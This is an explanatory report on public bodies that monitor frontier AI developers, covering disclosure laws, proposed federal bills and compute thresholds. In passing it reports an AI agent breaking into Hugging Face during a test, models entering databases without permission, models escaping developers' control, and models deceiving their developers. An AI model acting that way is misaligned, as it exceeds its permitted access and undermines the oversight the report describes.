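# Government Bodies That Monitor Frontier AI Developers: The Powers Needed to See Risks and Raise the Alarm

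## What such a body is for, and which ones exist

A monitoring body for frontier AI is a public office that tracks what the leading AI companies are building and warns others when something appears to be going wrong. Most regulators instead tell companies what to do and then check that they have done it. No government had given an office the task of monitoring frontier AI before 2023. By December 2026, offices in Brussels, London, Washington and Sacramento had some version of that task, New York was about to join them, and a bill before the US House of Representatives would create another such office.

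### The basic terms

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. "General-purpose" means that the same model can write software, answer questions about chemistry and draft a contract, whereas older systems did one job each. Because the most capable models keep changing, the term is hard to apply in law, and American lawmakers have mostly used computing power as a substitute. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, sets the threshold at 10^26 computing operations, counting the original training run and any later fine-tuning. A chip that performs a thousand trillion operations a second would take more than 3,000 years to reach that total, while ten thousand such chips running at full speed would take just under four months.

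A *frontier developer* is a company that has trained a frontier model or has begun to train one. The definition therefore covers a company while its model is still unfinished and unreleased.

*Visibility* is a public body's timely and checkable knowledge of what developers are building, what it can do and what has gone wrong. Timing matters because an account that reaches officials six months after a model's release comes too late to affect the release, even if it is accurate. Officials also need to be able to test the account, because otherwise they have to take the company's word for it.

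*Raising the alarm* means using that knowledge to warn people who can act on it, such as the developer's own managers, other companies with similar models, the operators of a computer system under attack, or a minister with power to intervene. An office could see risks clearly and still fail to warn anyone, for instance by filing an incident report that nobody else reads.

### Why officials learn late

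The staff of a company that builds a frontier model know the most important facts about it, including how it behaved in testing, which safeguards failed and whether anyone has copied its weights (the numerical parameters that make the model work). They often know these things well before release, because developers commonly use new models internally first. Officials tend to find out when the company chooses to publish the information or when someone outside the company is harmed. In July 2026 the AI platform Hugging Face disclosed a break-in five days before OpenAI announced that one of its agents was responsible, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

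American law does little to change this. In September 2026 CNA reviewed the disclosure duties that already apply to AI companies and found that nearly all of them depend on a familiar kind of harm. Public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. All 50 states require notice when a breach exposes certain personal data. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company that misrepresents the safety of its product. But a developer that sees alarming behaviour in a test, with no breach, no injured consumer and no effect on investors, may have no clear duty to tell the public. California is a partial exception. Its 2025 law requires frontier developers to report certain dangerous incidents to the state, including some in which a model deceives its own developer. At the federal level there were only proposals, including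 one that its sponsor called a "catch-it-early and sound-the-alarm bill".

### Where the idea comes from

The proposal that governments should systematically monitor AI development is several years older than the present laws. Jess Whittlestone and Jack Clark set it out in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021). Clark had recently co-founded the AI developer Anthropic. They argued that AI moves faster than ordinary policymaking, and that governments make this worse by relying on others for basic information about it. They wanted governments to fund permanent teams to measure the capabilities and effects of AI systems, so that officials could notice a threatening change early. Much of what they wanted to measure was already public, such as published research and commercial systems. They asked for staff and measurement tools more than for legal powers over companies.

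Two years later the leading models were commercial products, and their makers published less about them. Markus Anderljung, Joslyn Barnhart and colleagues responded in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) by proposing three building blocks: a process for setting safety standards, registration and reporting to give regulators visibility into how companies develop their models, and a means of making companies comply. They argued that the ordinary approach of waiting for a product to cause harm would not work because dangerous capabilities can appear in a model unexpectedly, developers struggle to stop misuse once a model is in circulation, and copies spread. Visibility in this scheme supports the other two blocks, and supporters of monitoring still disagree about whether it can do much good without them.

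The version that became law was California's. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter safety bill in September 2024 and asked a group of academics for advice. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) described its approach as "trust but verify". Lawmakers followed much of the report in autumn 2025 when they passed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53.

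The phrase describes a division of labour. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) explains that companies hold most of the technical expertise, so the state lets them design their own risk management but requires them to disclose the evidence behind it. Public bodies then check the companies' claims. The paper justifies this approach with what it calls an evidence dilemma. Lawmakers who act early may lock in a bad policy, and those who wait may leave the public exposed, so legislation should first aim to produce better evidence. One year into SB 53, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues think the approach is sound but verification is underdeveloped. California still needs stronger means of evaluating models, and has yet to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The writers are sympathetic to the approach, so their doubts about verification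 carry more weight than their praise. One has since joined the California agency that receives the reports, and another, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped lead the 2025 report, has moved to Anthropic.

### The bodies in December 2026

| Body | Legal basis | Status in December 2026 | Main power |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Governor's Office of Emergency Services | SB 53 (2025) | Law in force since January 2026 | Receives reports of critical safety incidents and summaries of developers' risk assessments for internal use |
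| New York: an office within the Department of Financial Services | RAISE Act, signed December 2025 | Law takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Will receive incident reports and publish a yearly report |
| Illinois: state authorities under SB 315 | State statute (2026) | Passed in 2026 | Oversight of developers' disclosures, on a pattern similar to California's |
| EU AI Office, part of the European Commission | EU AI Act (2024) | Operating; enforcement powers since August 2026 | Can demand documents and evaluate models; the Commission can fine developers |
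| UK AI Security Institute | None in statute; part of a government department | Operating | Tests models by agreement with developers |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | None in statute; part of the Commerce Department | Weakened by departures in mid-2026 | Tests models by agreement with developers |
| White House Super Intelligence Force | Presidential announcement, October 2026 | Active in November 2026 | Consults companies and public groups |
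| Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | FRONTIER Act (bill) | Proposed only | Would write rules, receive incident reports and license outside assessors |

The offices in the table have little in common beyond their subject. California's is an emergency-management agency whose staff spend most of their time on wildfires and earthquakes. The British institute employs specialists who test unreleased models, but it cannot legally compel a developer to cooperate. Only the EU AI Office has both technical staff and a statutory right to demand documents and examine a model. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues note that New York and Illinois drew on California's example. The Illinois measure was new when the first big federal draft appeared in June 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

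It is hard to say which office in Washington is the monitor. CAISI, which sits within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), looked like the natural candidate. The June draft devoted part of a subtitle to it, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. The FRONTIER Act, which followed in July, does not mention CAISI and gives the duties intended for it to the new Under Secretary. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out the omission and connects it with a longer decline at CAISI, which had just lost Chris Fall and Paul Christiano. The omission is plain from the bill, but the essay is one critic's reading, and its forecast that CAISI will not function well in the near future is opinion.

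In early October 2026, a week after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies, President Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). He put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported that its task was to reach out to consumers, public-interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies. This is a consultation role and includes no stated right to inspect. On 5 November the Justice Department set up a task force to work with Clayton. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) described it as aimed at foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters who might compromise American AI. Its stated targets do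 not include the developers' own conduct.

The force's name comes from Executive Order 14434 of 29 September, which directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) advises companies that the order changes no statute and places no duty on them. But NIST has begun to change its wording, so CAISI may later appear under another name.

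### The FRONTIER Act after the midterm elections

The FRONTIER Act's full title is the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with two more members from each party (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). It grew out of the June draft, the 269-page Great American AI Act. According to Saxena (*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026), the sponsors broke up that draft because it would have had to pass through as many as eight House committees.

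The bill would bring together in one federal office most of the monitoring functions that the table shows spread across different bodies. The new Under Secretary would register large developers, set minimum requirements for their safety frameworks (their written accounts of how they assess and limit severe risks), receive incident reports and license private organisations to assess the biggest companies. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. In exchange, states could no longer impose new obligations on transparency, auditing or incident reporting for catastrophic risks. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the kind this clause targets.

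Progress has been slow. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill, H.R. 9925, as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, with a second referral to the Science Committee. Saxena reported that in September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined package could be ready for a floor vote in December. By 18 November the bill had 11 co-sponsors, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). On 2 December, Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) still described states as legislating because Congress had not.

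The elections of 3 November changed who controls the text. Democrats won both chambers, by at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Obernolte kept his seat by a few thousand votes in a district that state Democrats had redrawn to be safely Republican, according to *Republican Rep. Obernolte declared winner in tight Southern California congressional race* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). From January he will be in the minority and Trahan in the majority.

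She has already begun to rewrite the bill. On 19 November she released an outline that would let state laws stand if they are more protective than the federal one, an approach called floor pre-emption. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that the full text was still not public ten days later. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, add that the new version would widen incident reporting and require disclosure and audits where AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not signed on, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

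The revision would improve monitoring by calling for more information from developers while keeping the state offices, but it faces obstacles to becoming law. If the present Congress does not pass it before ending on 3 January 2027, the bill lapses and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. They would also need the signature of a president who in September dismissed the AI companies' own calls for restraint and called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* The bill also now has competition from the left. Crowell & Moring list a measure from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would halt advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public from its risks.

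Without waiting for an agency, more than two dozen members of the House have joined a cross-party AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to act as a rapid-response group when an AI system malfunctions. According to Lau and colleagues, members would call their contacts in industry and the intelligence services, work out what happened and inform Congress. The plan depends on people in the companies choosing to respond.

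### The tasks in order

An effective monitoring body must do several things, each of which depends on the one before. It must **cover** the developers whose models could do serious damage, since a company outside its remit has no obligations to it. It must **collect** information that those developers would otherwise keep to themselves, on a regular schedule and when something goes wrong. It must **check** that information by reading internal documents, testing models or placing assessors inside the company. It must then **warn** someone who has the means to act, soon enough for the warning to be useful. Mistakes at an early step are hard to detect later. For example, officials who have never heard of a model cannot notice that its incident reports are missing.

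The office's last task is to **endure**, keeping its budget, specialists and independence through changes of government and long periods when it appears to have nothing to report. CAISI's history shows how little protection an office has without a statute. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it and gave it a new emphasis on standards and national security, without needing a vote in Congress.

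## Visibility compared with prescriptive rules

A developer could tell a monitoring body everything it knows about a dangerous model and still release the model, unless another law stopped it. A *prescriptive rule* is a legal requirement about what a developer must or must not do, rather than what it must disclose. American lawmakers spent much of 2026 arguing about whether to add such rules to disclosure, how strict the rules should be and who should write them.

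### One risk under six kinds of law

Suppose a company's own biologists find that its unreleased model can guide a person with a basic scientific education through most of the steps of making a dangerous virus. The kind of law in force determines what the company must do next and what an official can do about it.

| Kind of law | What the developer must do | What the official would know | What the official could do |
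|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose | Report the result and the planned safeguards | What the company tested and how it describes the result | Ask questions, warn others, punish a missing or false report |
| Disclose and be checked | Report, and let outsiders test the model | Whether the result and the safeguards hold up in someone else's hands | Publish findings and recommend changes |
| Follow its own published framework | Apply whatever safeguards the framework promises for such a result | What the company promised and, with inspection, whether it kept the promise | Punish a broken promise, but not a weak one |
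| Meet a general duty of care | Take reasonable steps to prevent an attack | The company's justification for its steps, usually on request | Challenge the steps as inadequate, in the end before a court |
| Meet government standards | Pass set tests and install safeguards of a set strength | How the model compares with a known standard | Order improvements and fine the company |
| Obtain a licence | Submit evidence and wait for permission | Whatever the office demands in an application | Refuse, delay or attach conditions |

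Officials have more power in each successive row of the table, but they do not always know more. An official enforcing a duty of care may learn of the virus result only after asking, or after an attack. An official with a right to test models could find it before release and still be unable to stop the company. A licensing office without biologists would have to base its decision on the company's paperwork. Every kind of law in the table therefore needs an office with access and competent staff.

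Real laws mix these obligations. California's SB 53 requires disclosure and also makes large developers follow the frameworks they publish. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, which is closer to a duty of care. None of the three American state laws requires developers to get permission before release. But *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan for federal legislation published in August 2026 by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), says the Trump administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". If that is right, developers already face a kind of informal licensing without published conditions.

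The leading companies have proposed federal laws of their own, which are towards the lighter end of the range. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI accepts that the most capable models should undergo a compulsory federal evaluation before public release, once CAISI has the staff to carry it out. CAISI could confirm the virus result and recommend stronger safeguards, and OpenAI would have to publish the findings and its response. OpenAI would still decide whether to release the model, because CAISI's role would be "not to approve or block deployments".

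Anthropic has proposed a bill that includes a narrow power to stop a model. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft under which outside evaluators would report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model. The department would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control. The virus case might qualify, but a judge would have to accept that an attack was near.

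### The case for starting with visibility

Biology illustrates the evidence dilemma that Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe. A legislature that acted now might require a written virology exam for models and a filter on certain questions. Developers would comply, but the real danger might lie in a model's help with failed laboratory experiments, which neither measure would catch. By the time this became clear, companies would have built their testing around the rule, and the legislature would find it hard to change. But waiting for better evidence is also dangerous, because that evidence could come from an attack.

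A bill from July 2026 suggests that quickly written rules can easily leave out cases they should cover. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agent had broken into Hugging Face. The bill would make companies keep the ability to shut down their systems and report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security. It covers only systems offered to outsiders, and only incidents outside structured testing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The break-in began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released, so the bill as introduced would probably not have covered it.

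Singer, Ziosi and colleagues can claim some success for gathering evidence first, because risks that were hypothetical when California began its work are now documented. Models have found and exploited previously unknown software flaws and entered outside databases without permission. This evidence also weakens the argument for delaying prescriptive rules further, at least for cyberattacks.

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) offers a more general method for deciding how detailed a requirement should be. Its scale runs from principles, such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure", to rules, such as an order to test for dangerous capabilities by a named protocol. Rules give companies certainty and are easier to enforce than principles, but they encourage box-ticking and go out of date, whereas principles adapt to new facts. The right point on the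 scale depends on how well experts understand the risk, whether they know what behaviour would reduce it, how much companies need legal certainty and how far the companies' interests match the public's. A legislature must also consider who has the expertise to fill in the details and can update them quickly.

Schuett and colleagues apply these questions to nine safety practices from a British government list. They favour abstract wording for dangerous-capability testing because there is no settled best practice. The techniques that reveal a model's full capabilities also vary from model to model, and the developer's staff usually know them best. An official who prescribed the virus test in detail might choose a method that made the model look safer than it was.

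They reach the opposite conclusion about reporting, where requirements "should likely be quite specific". Officials already know roughly which categories of information to ask for, and many developers already publish model cards, which are standard descriptions of a model and its limits. Developers have reasons to withhold information, including protecting their intellectual property. Under a vague duty to be transparent, a company could report that it had "completed biological testing" and leave out what it found. A monitoring body can therefore write detailed reporting rules from the start, even while the best safeguards remain uncertain.

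Schuett and colleagues call for more than disclosure. They would immediately require developers to keep risk at an acceptable level, and would give regulators powers to investigate and to correct bad practice. They suggest that some regulators might work permanently in developers' offices. Meanwhile, governments would hire experts and move towards more detailed rules as good practice emerged.

Their advice depends on seven stated assumptions:

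- Experts understand the risks poorly, and the risks change quickly.
- Many safety practices are still new.
- Developers are best placed to invent better practices.
- Developers' incentives differ from the public interest.
- Regulators have limited expertise and information.
- Regulators can nevertheless judge a company's practices more easily than they can write detailed rules.
- Frontier developers are rich enough to cope with legal uncertainty.

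The assumption about regulators' judgement looks doubtful in the United States in late 2026, where an emergency-management agency receives California's reports and CAISI has lost senior staff. An office that cannot tell whether safeguards against virus-making are adequate cannot enforce a principle that requires adequate safeguards. It might do better with a crude rule that it can check. Schuett and colleagues accept that a more rule-based system may be better if their assumptions do not hold, and note that American nuclear regulation began with concrete rules and later moved towards principles.

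### The case for binding standards

Disclosure can work as intended and still leave the virus risk in place. The company files an accurate report, the official reads it, and the model goes on sale. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) made this its main complaint, objecting that California's law contains no requirement to mitigate a catastrophic risk "in any way". The objection is slightly too strong, because a developer that has promised a safeguard in its framework must provide it or face a penalty. But developers write these promises themselves, and the prospect of a fine gives them a reason to keep the promises loose.

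Demand for firmer rules grew after the incidents of summer 2026. On 16 September, 20 organisations and five individuals wrote to Senate leaders in a letter published by ARI (2026). The signatories included groups as different as Consumer Reports, the Future of Life Institute and the Institute for Family Studies. They argued that companies' voluntary openness would not be enough without "binding federal standards". They wanted the government to set those standards, independent auditors to examine models before both internal and public use, and states to remain free to go further than Congress.

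Some of the signatories' complaints are about poor visibility. They wrote that companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models, and that neither lawmakers nor the public could tell whether companies kept their own commitments. Stronger reporting duties and a right of inspection could address both problems. Only government standards could address their other complaint, that companies set their own safety rules. The signatories proposed no particular standard, which leaves open whether officials yet know enough to write a good one.

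Under ARI's blueprint, developers would still write their own safety frameworks, but a federal regulator would set minimum requirements for them and revise these on a fixed cycle. The revisions would draw on companies' published commitments, CAISI's analysis, independent research and the results of past inspections. Every framework would have to cover five subjects, including biological threats. For these threats, a developer would have to explain how it tests its models, why those tests suffice, which results oblige it to act and when it will notify the government. The regulator could change technical requirements as the science improved, but could not lower the level of protection.

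Officials would then check whether each developer follows its framework and whether the framework is good enough. ARI would eventually let accredited private assessors help check compliance, but would always require the government to judge adequacy itself. In the virus case, inspectors might find that the company had followed its framework and still order a change, because the framework had allowed a dangerous model through. SB 53 gives California no comparable power to order changes.

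This scheme still depends on visibility. Companies would report confidentially on how far AI systems had taken over AI research, because ARI thinks this is the development most likely to outpace the regulator's review cycle. The blueprint's weak point is staffing. ARI says there is no healthy market in private assessors, so the government would have to conduct every examination at first and would need many more specialists than it has now.

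### The objection that mandates slow or entrench developers

Companies and politicians raise two objections to mandates, about competition and about speed. On competition, OpenAI warns against "unnecessary barriers for startups, researchers, and developers building on top of frontier capabilities", and wants a framework that reduces risk "without locking today's industry structure into law". Compliance has fixed costs, such as lawyers and test engineers, that a large company can bear more easily than a small one. OpenAI, itself a large company, makes this point to argue for narrow mandates, not against all mandates.

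Most drafters answer the competition objection by exempting smaller companies. ARI would cover only a handful of well-funded developers. According to Baker Botts' summary, Anthropic's published framework would apply only to developers of very large models with more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or more than $1 billion in yearly AI research spending. An exemption protects newcomers, but it would also mean that a small company would not have to report a dangerous biology model.

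Exemptions do not reduce delays for the companies that remain covered. OpenAI proposes a legal deadline for each federal evaluation, after which the developer could release its model without penalty even if CAISI had not finished. This would spare companies a long queue, but an understaffed office would let models through untested, which is a serious drawback given CAISI's condition in 2026. A duty to disclose avoids the delay because developers do not have to wait for an official's answer, but for the same reason the official may read the report too late.

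President Trump's objection is broader. He said in September that existing authorities give the government adequate tools to regulate and prosecute technology companies, Reuters reported. The federal disclosure duties that CNA reviewed do not support this claim, since most apply only after harm to investors, consumers or personal data. Not all business groups agree with him, either. According to Lau and colleagues, Leadership Now Project, an association of business leaders, has asked for mandatory incident reports and for government authority to halt models that pose a catastrophic risk.

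### California's move from SB 1047 to SB 53

California's legislature tried a prescriptive law before it settled on disclosure. State senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024, would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety protocol, keep the ability to shut a model down and hire independent auditors every year. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling mass casualties, including through biological weapons. The company in the virus case would have had to hold its model back until it had reduced the risk to a reasonable level, and the state's attorney general could have sued it if it did not. The bill did not specify exact safeguards, so it came closest to a duty of care.

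Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that it singled out models by their size and cost, although a small specialised model might be just as dangerous. He feared it would give the public a false sense of security, and he asked for rules based more firmly on evidence about what AI systems can do. His advisers responded with *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which tried to leave room for innovation while reducing material risks.

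Wiener's second bill, SB 53, became law exactly a year after the veto. It kept the written safety framework and whistleblower protections, and it required developers to report critical safety incidents. It dropped the compulsory audits and the ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models. Each violation carries a civil penalty of up to $1 million. Newsom's stated objection to size-based thresholds applies to SB 53 too, because it also identifies frontier models by the computing power used to train them. The two bills differed most in how much they demanded of developers.

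California gave up the power to stop the virus model and in return got a law that New York and Illinois were willing to copy. OpenAI now calls the three state laws a foundation for federal legislation, "not its endpoint". Crowell & Moring report that Wiener, who was elected to the US House in November 2026, wants to go beyond disclosure, with federal safety standards, independent verification and fines for companies that violate the standards.

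### The Senate's duty-of-care draft

The Senate came closest to a federal duty of care in September 2026, when Republicans John Thune, the majority leader, and Ted Cruz, the Commerce Committee chairman, negotiated a bill with Democrat Amy Klobuchar. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports the terms that Senate aides described to Reuters. Developers of the most advanced models would have to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge its decisions in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws.

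Reuters later added that the commerce secretary might ask a company for evidence of reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test its products. This would have combined a duty of care with the visibility needed to enforce it. In the virus case, the secretary could have demanded the biologists' results, had government staff repeat the tests, and stopped the release if the safeguards looked weak. But Reuters could not establish what would count as "reasonable", and the negotiators had published no text. The reports relied on unnamed aides and a lobbyist, so the terms may have been less settled than they sounded.

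The talks stalled quickly. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce the bill the following week. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described disputes over how far the bill should go, but still called it the most likely vehicle for action that year. By 29 September, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that Cruz and Klobuchar agreed the talks were at a standstill. Cruz said that any committee vote would have to wait for the session after the election.

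In November he said he hoped the parties would find common ground on catastrophic risk in the next Congress, as WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* reported. On 4 December, AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) listed federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation, incident reports and transparency rules among the leading proposals. Lawmakers had no clear consensus on which of these kinds of law to enact.

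### Whether disclosure alone changes conduct

SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, and several developers published safety frameworks before any law required them, so it is hard to tell what the law itself has changed. Disclosure probably changes a company's conduct only when someone who learns of a danger can penalize the company for ignoring it. Customers and investors can damage its reputation, courts can hold it liable, and legislators can pass new laws.

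Reputational pressure depends on information that reaches the public, and much of what a developer tells a government stays confidential. It can also discourage candour, because a company that publishes its virus result may suffer more than a rival that never ran the test. Reuters reported that AI-related shares fell worldwide on 14 September after leaders of the largest companies called for slower development. The fall gives executives a reason to think that talking openly about danger could lower their share price, although many things move share prices and it does not prove that investors will punish a particular unsafe model.

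Disclosure strengthens liability because it leaves a record. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and a company that has reported a danger cannot easily tell a court that it knew nothing about it. But the prospect of leaving a record can deter a company from looking for dangers, unless the law also requires tests and lets inspectors confirm they were done. Lawsuits are also a poor remedy for an epidemic, since they come after the deaths and the damages could exceed what the developer could pay. Crowell & Moring lists new grounds for lawsuits in bills from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy and from Representative Trahan, but these concern hacking and would not cover the virus case.

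Disclosure's effect on later legislation is the easiest to see. OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in led to the Kill Switch Act within two days, and Democrats plan to examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents when they take over the committees in January, according to Lau and colleagues. State laws also add pressure. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports compulsory audits, told AP that state legislation and public concern had made her more optimistic about a federal law than she was a year earlier. So far, the disclosures of 2026 have produced bills in Congress but no federal statute, and a developer can release a model long before a legislature finishes responding to a disclosure.

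## Deciding which developers to cover

A monitoring office needs reports from developers to learn how dangerous a model is, so a law cannot easily use danger to decide who must report. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) adds that such a test would give developers a reason not to look for dangerous abilities. Lawmakers have instead relied on quantities a company can measure: the computing power it uses to train a model, its revenue and its spending on AI development.

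A compute test covers a company that trains a large model even if it has no customers, but it misses a smaller model that reaches the same abilities through better methods. Revenue is easier to check, because companies already keep accounts of it, and a revenue test spares start-ups. However, it also misses a laboratory that trains frontier models for years on investors' money without selling anything. A spending test covers that laboratory, but it misses a company that copies a frontier model for a small fraction of the original cost. It can also cover a company that spends heavily on AI without building anything dangerous.

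### Estimating training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train a model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) call it an "imperfect proxy" for what a model can do, but favour it because it combines the size of the model and the amount of training data in one number. For a language model the usual estimate is:

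operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to produce a prediction and about four more to calculate how to adjust the parameters. Many large models use only some of their parameters for any one token, and the estimate counts only these active parameters.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^12 (a trillion) active parameters on 2 × 10^13 (20 trillion) tokens. The total is 6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13, or 1.2 × 10^26 operations, which is just over the threshold in the American laws.

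The developer can check this figure against its hardware. If it has 50,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, they perform 2 × 10^19 a second in total and finish the job in about 69 days. EU officials accept estimates based on either the model's design or the hardware if they are accurate to within 30 percent, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). An error of that size wouldn't affect whether this model is covered in Europe, where the threshold is 10^25, but it could in California. An estimate 30 percent below 1.2 × 10^26 would be 8.4 × 10^25, which is under the state's threshold.

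### Later training and computing at run time

The formula fits pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then train the model further, for example by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers to problems. Ball and Ramakrishnan write that pretraining once took about 99 percent of the total, but that by mid-2025 observers put the later stages at 10 to 20 percent and expected that share to grow.

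California, New York and the FRONTIER Act all count this later training. A developer that used 8.5 × 10^25 operations for pretraining would stay under the American threshold if later training made up 10 percent of the total, but would cross it at 20 percent. The developer may not know when it starts whether it will cross the threshold.

Later training is also harder to count. In reinforcement learning, a model may write thousands of attempted answers, and writing an answer takes fewer operations per token than learning from it, so the factor of six no longer applies. Ball and Ramakrishnan list other doubtful cases. A developer may use one model to write training data for another, or restart a failed run from an earlier point and repeat part of the work. A future model might keep learning while customers use it. The American definitions do not specify how to count any of these, so a developer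 near the threshold could choose the method that kept it below.

The training total excludes the computing power a model uses to answer questions. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, performed better on many tasks when it had longer to work on an answer. A few months later the smaller o3-mini matched o1 in mathematics and coding, although Ball and Ramakrishnan think the mini models are unlikely to have crossed 10^26. A developer can also run hundreds of small models together on one task, but the compute test treats each as a small model, however capable the group is.

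### The thresholds in four laws

| Law | Compute line | Test for heavier duties | How officials can change coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year | A state department sends the legislature recommendations each year, the first by 1 January 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | More than 10^26 | Same as California | The new office can recommend changes in its yearly report |
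| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 for a presumption of "systemic risk" | None based on the company's size | The Commission can designate further models |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | More than 10^26 | *Large:* revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over 36 months. *Very large:* revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over 36 months | The Under Secretary can raise the thresholds but cannot lower them |

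All three American texts require incident reporting from developers that reach the compute threshold, but require safety frameworks only from larger companies. The FRONTIER Act requires outside assessment only for developers in its top tier. The EU also applies lighter documentation duties to general-purpose models trained with about 10^23 operations or more.

New York copied its current test from California's. Its legislature had first passed a version that combined a threshold of 10^26 operations with training costs above $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026). The June draft of the federal bill also used a threshold of $500 million in annual revenue, Cybersecurity Dive reported. The draft's duties for large developers would not have applied to a laboratory with large investors but no sales.

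The FRONTIER Act's sponsors added a spending test, but a developer must meet both that test and the revenue test to move above the lowest tier. A laboratory that spends $5 billion in three years and earns nothing therefore stays in the lowest tier. Representative Scott Franklin, one of the sponsors, spoke of "tying coverage to substantial AI research and development investments" in the announcement from the Office of Rep. Obernolte, but this description omits the revenue test.

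The federal test is also sometimes narrower than California's for companies with sales. A company that had $600 million in revenue last year and spent $700 million on AI over three years would be a large developer under California's law but not under the FRONTIER Act. If the federal bill displaced the state law, this company would no longer have to publish a safety framework.

The bill text before the U.S. House of Representatives also has drafting problems. It prints the compute threshold as "10 × 26", which literally means 260 operations. The summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan gives the intended figure, 10^26. The definition of an affiliate is a more serious problem. The bill adds affiliates' revenue and spending to a developer's own, so that a rich parent company cannot avoid coverage by putting its laboratory in a small subsidiary. But it defines affiliates as companies linked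 "through an intermediary", so a parent that owned the laboratory directly might argue that its own revenue and spending did not count. California's definition covers both direct and indirect control.

The rule that thresholds can only rise is harder to excuse as an oversight. The bill directs the Under Secretary to consider advances in training efficiency. Those advances are a reason to lower thresholds, because they let a developer build an equally dangerous model with less computing power. California's legislature recognised this problem in its findings for SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). It accepted that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that the state may then need another law.

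### Three invented developers

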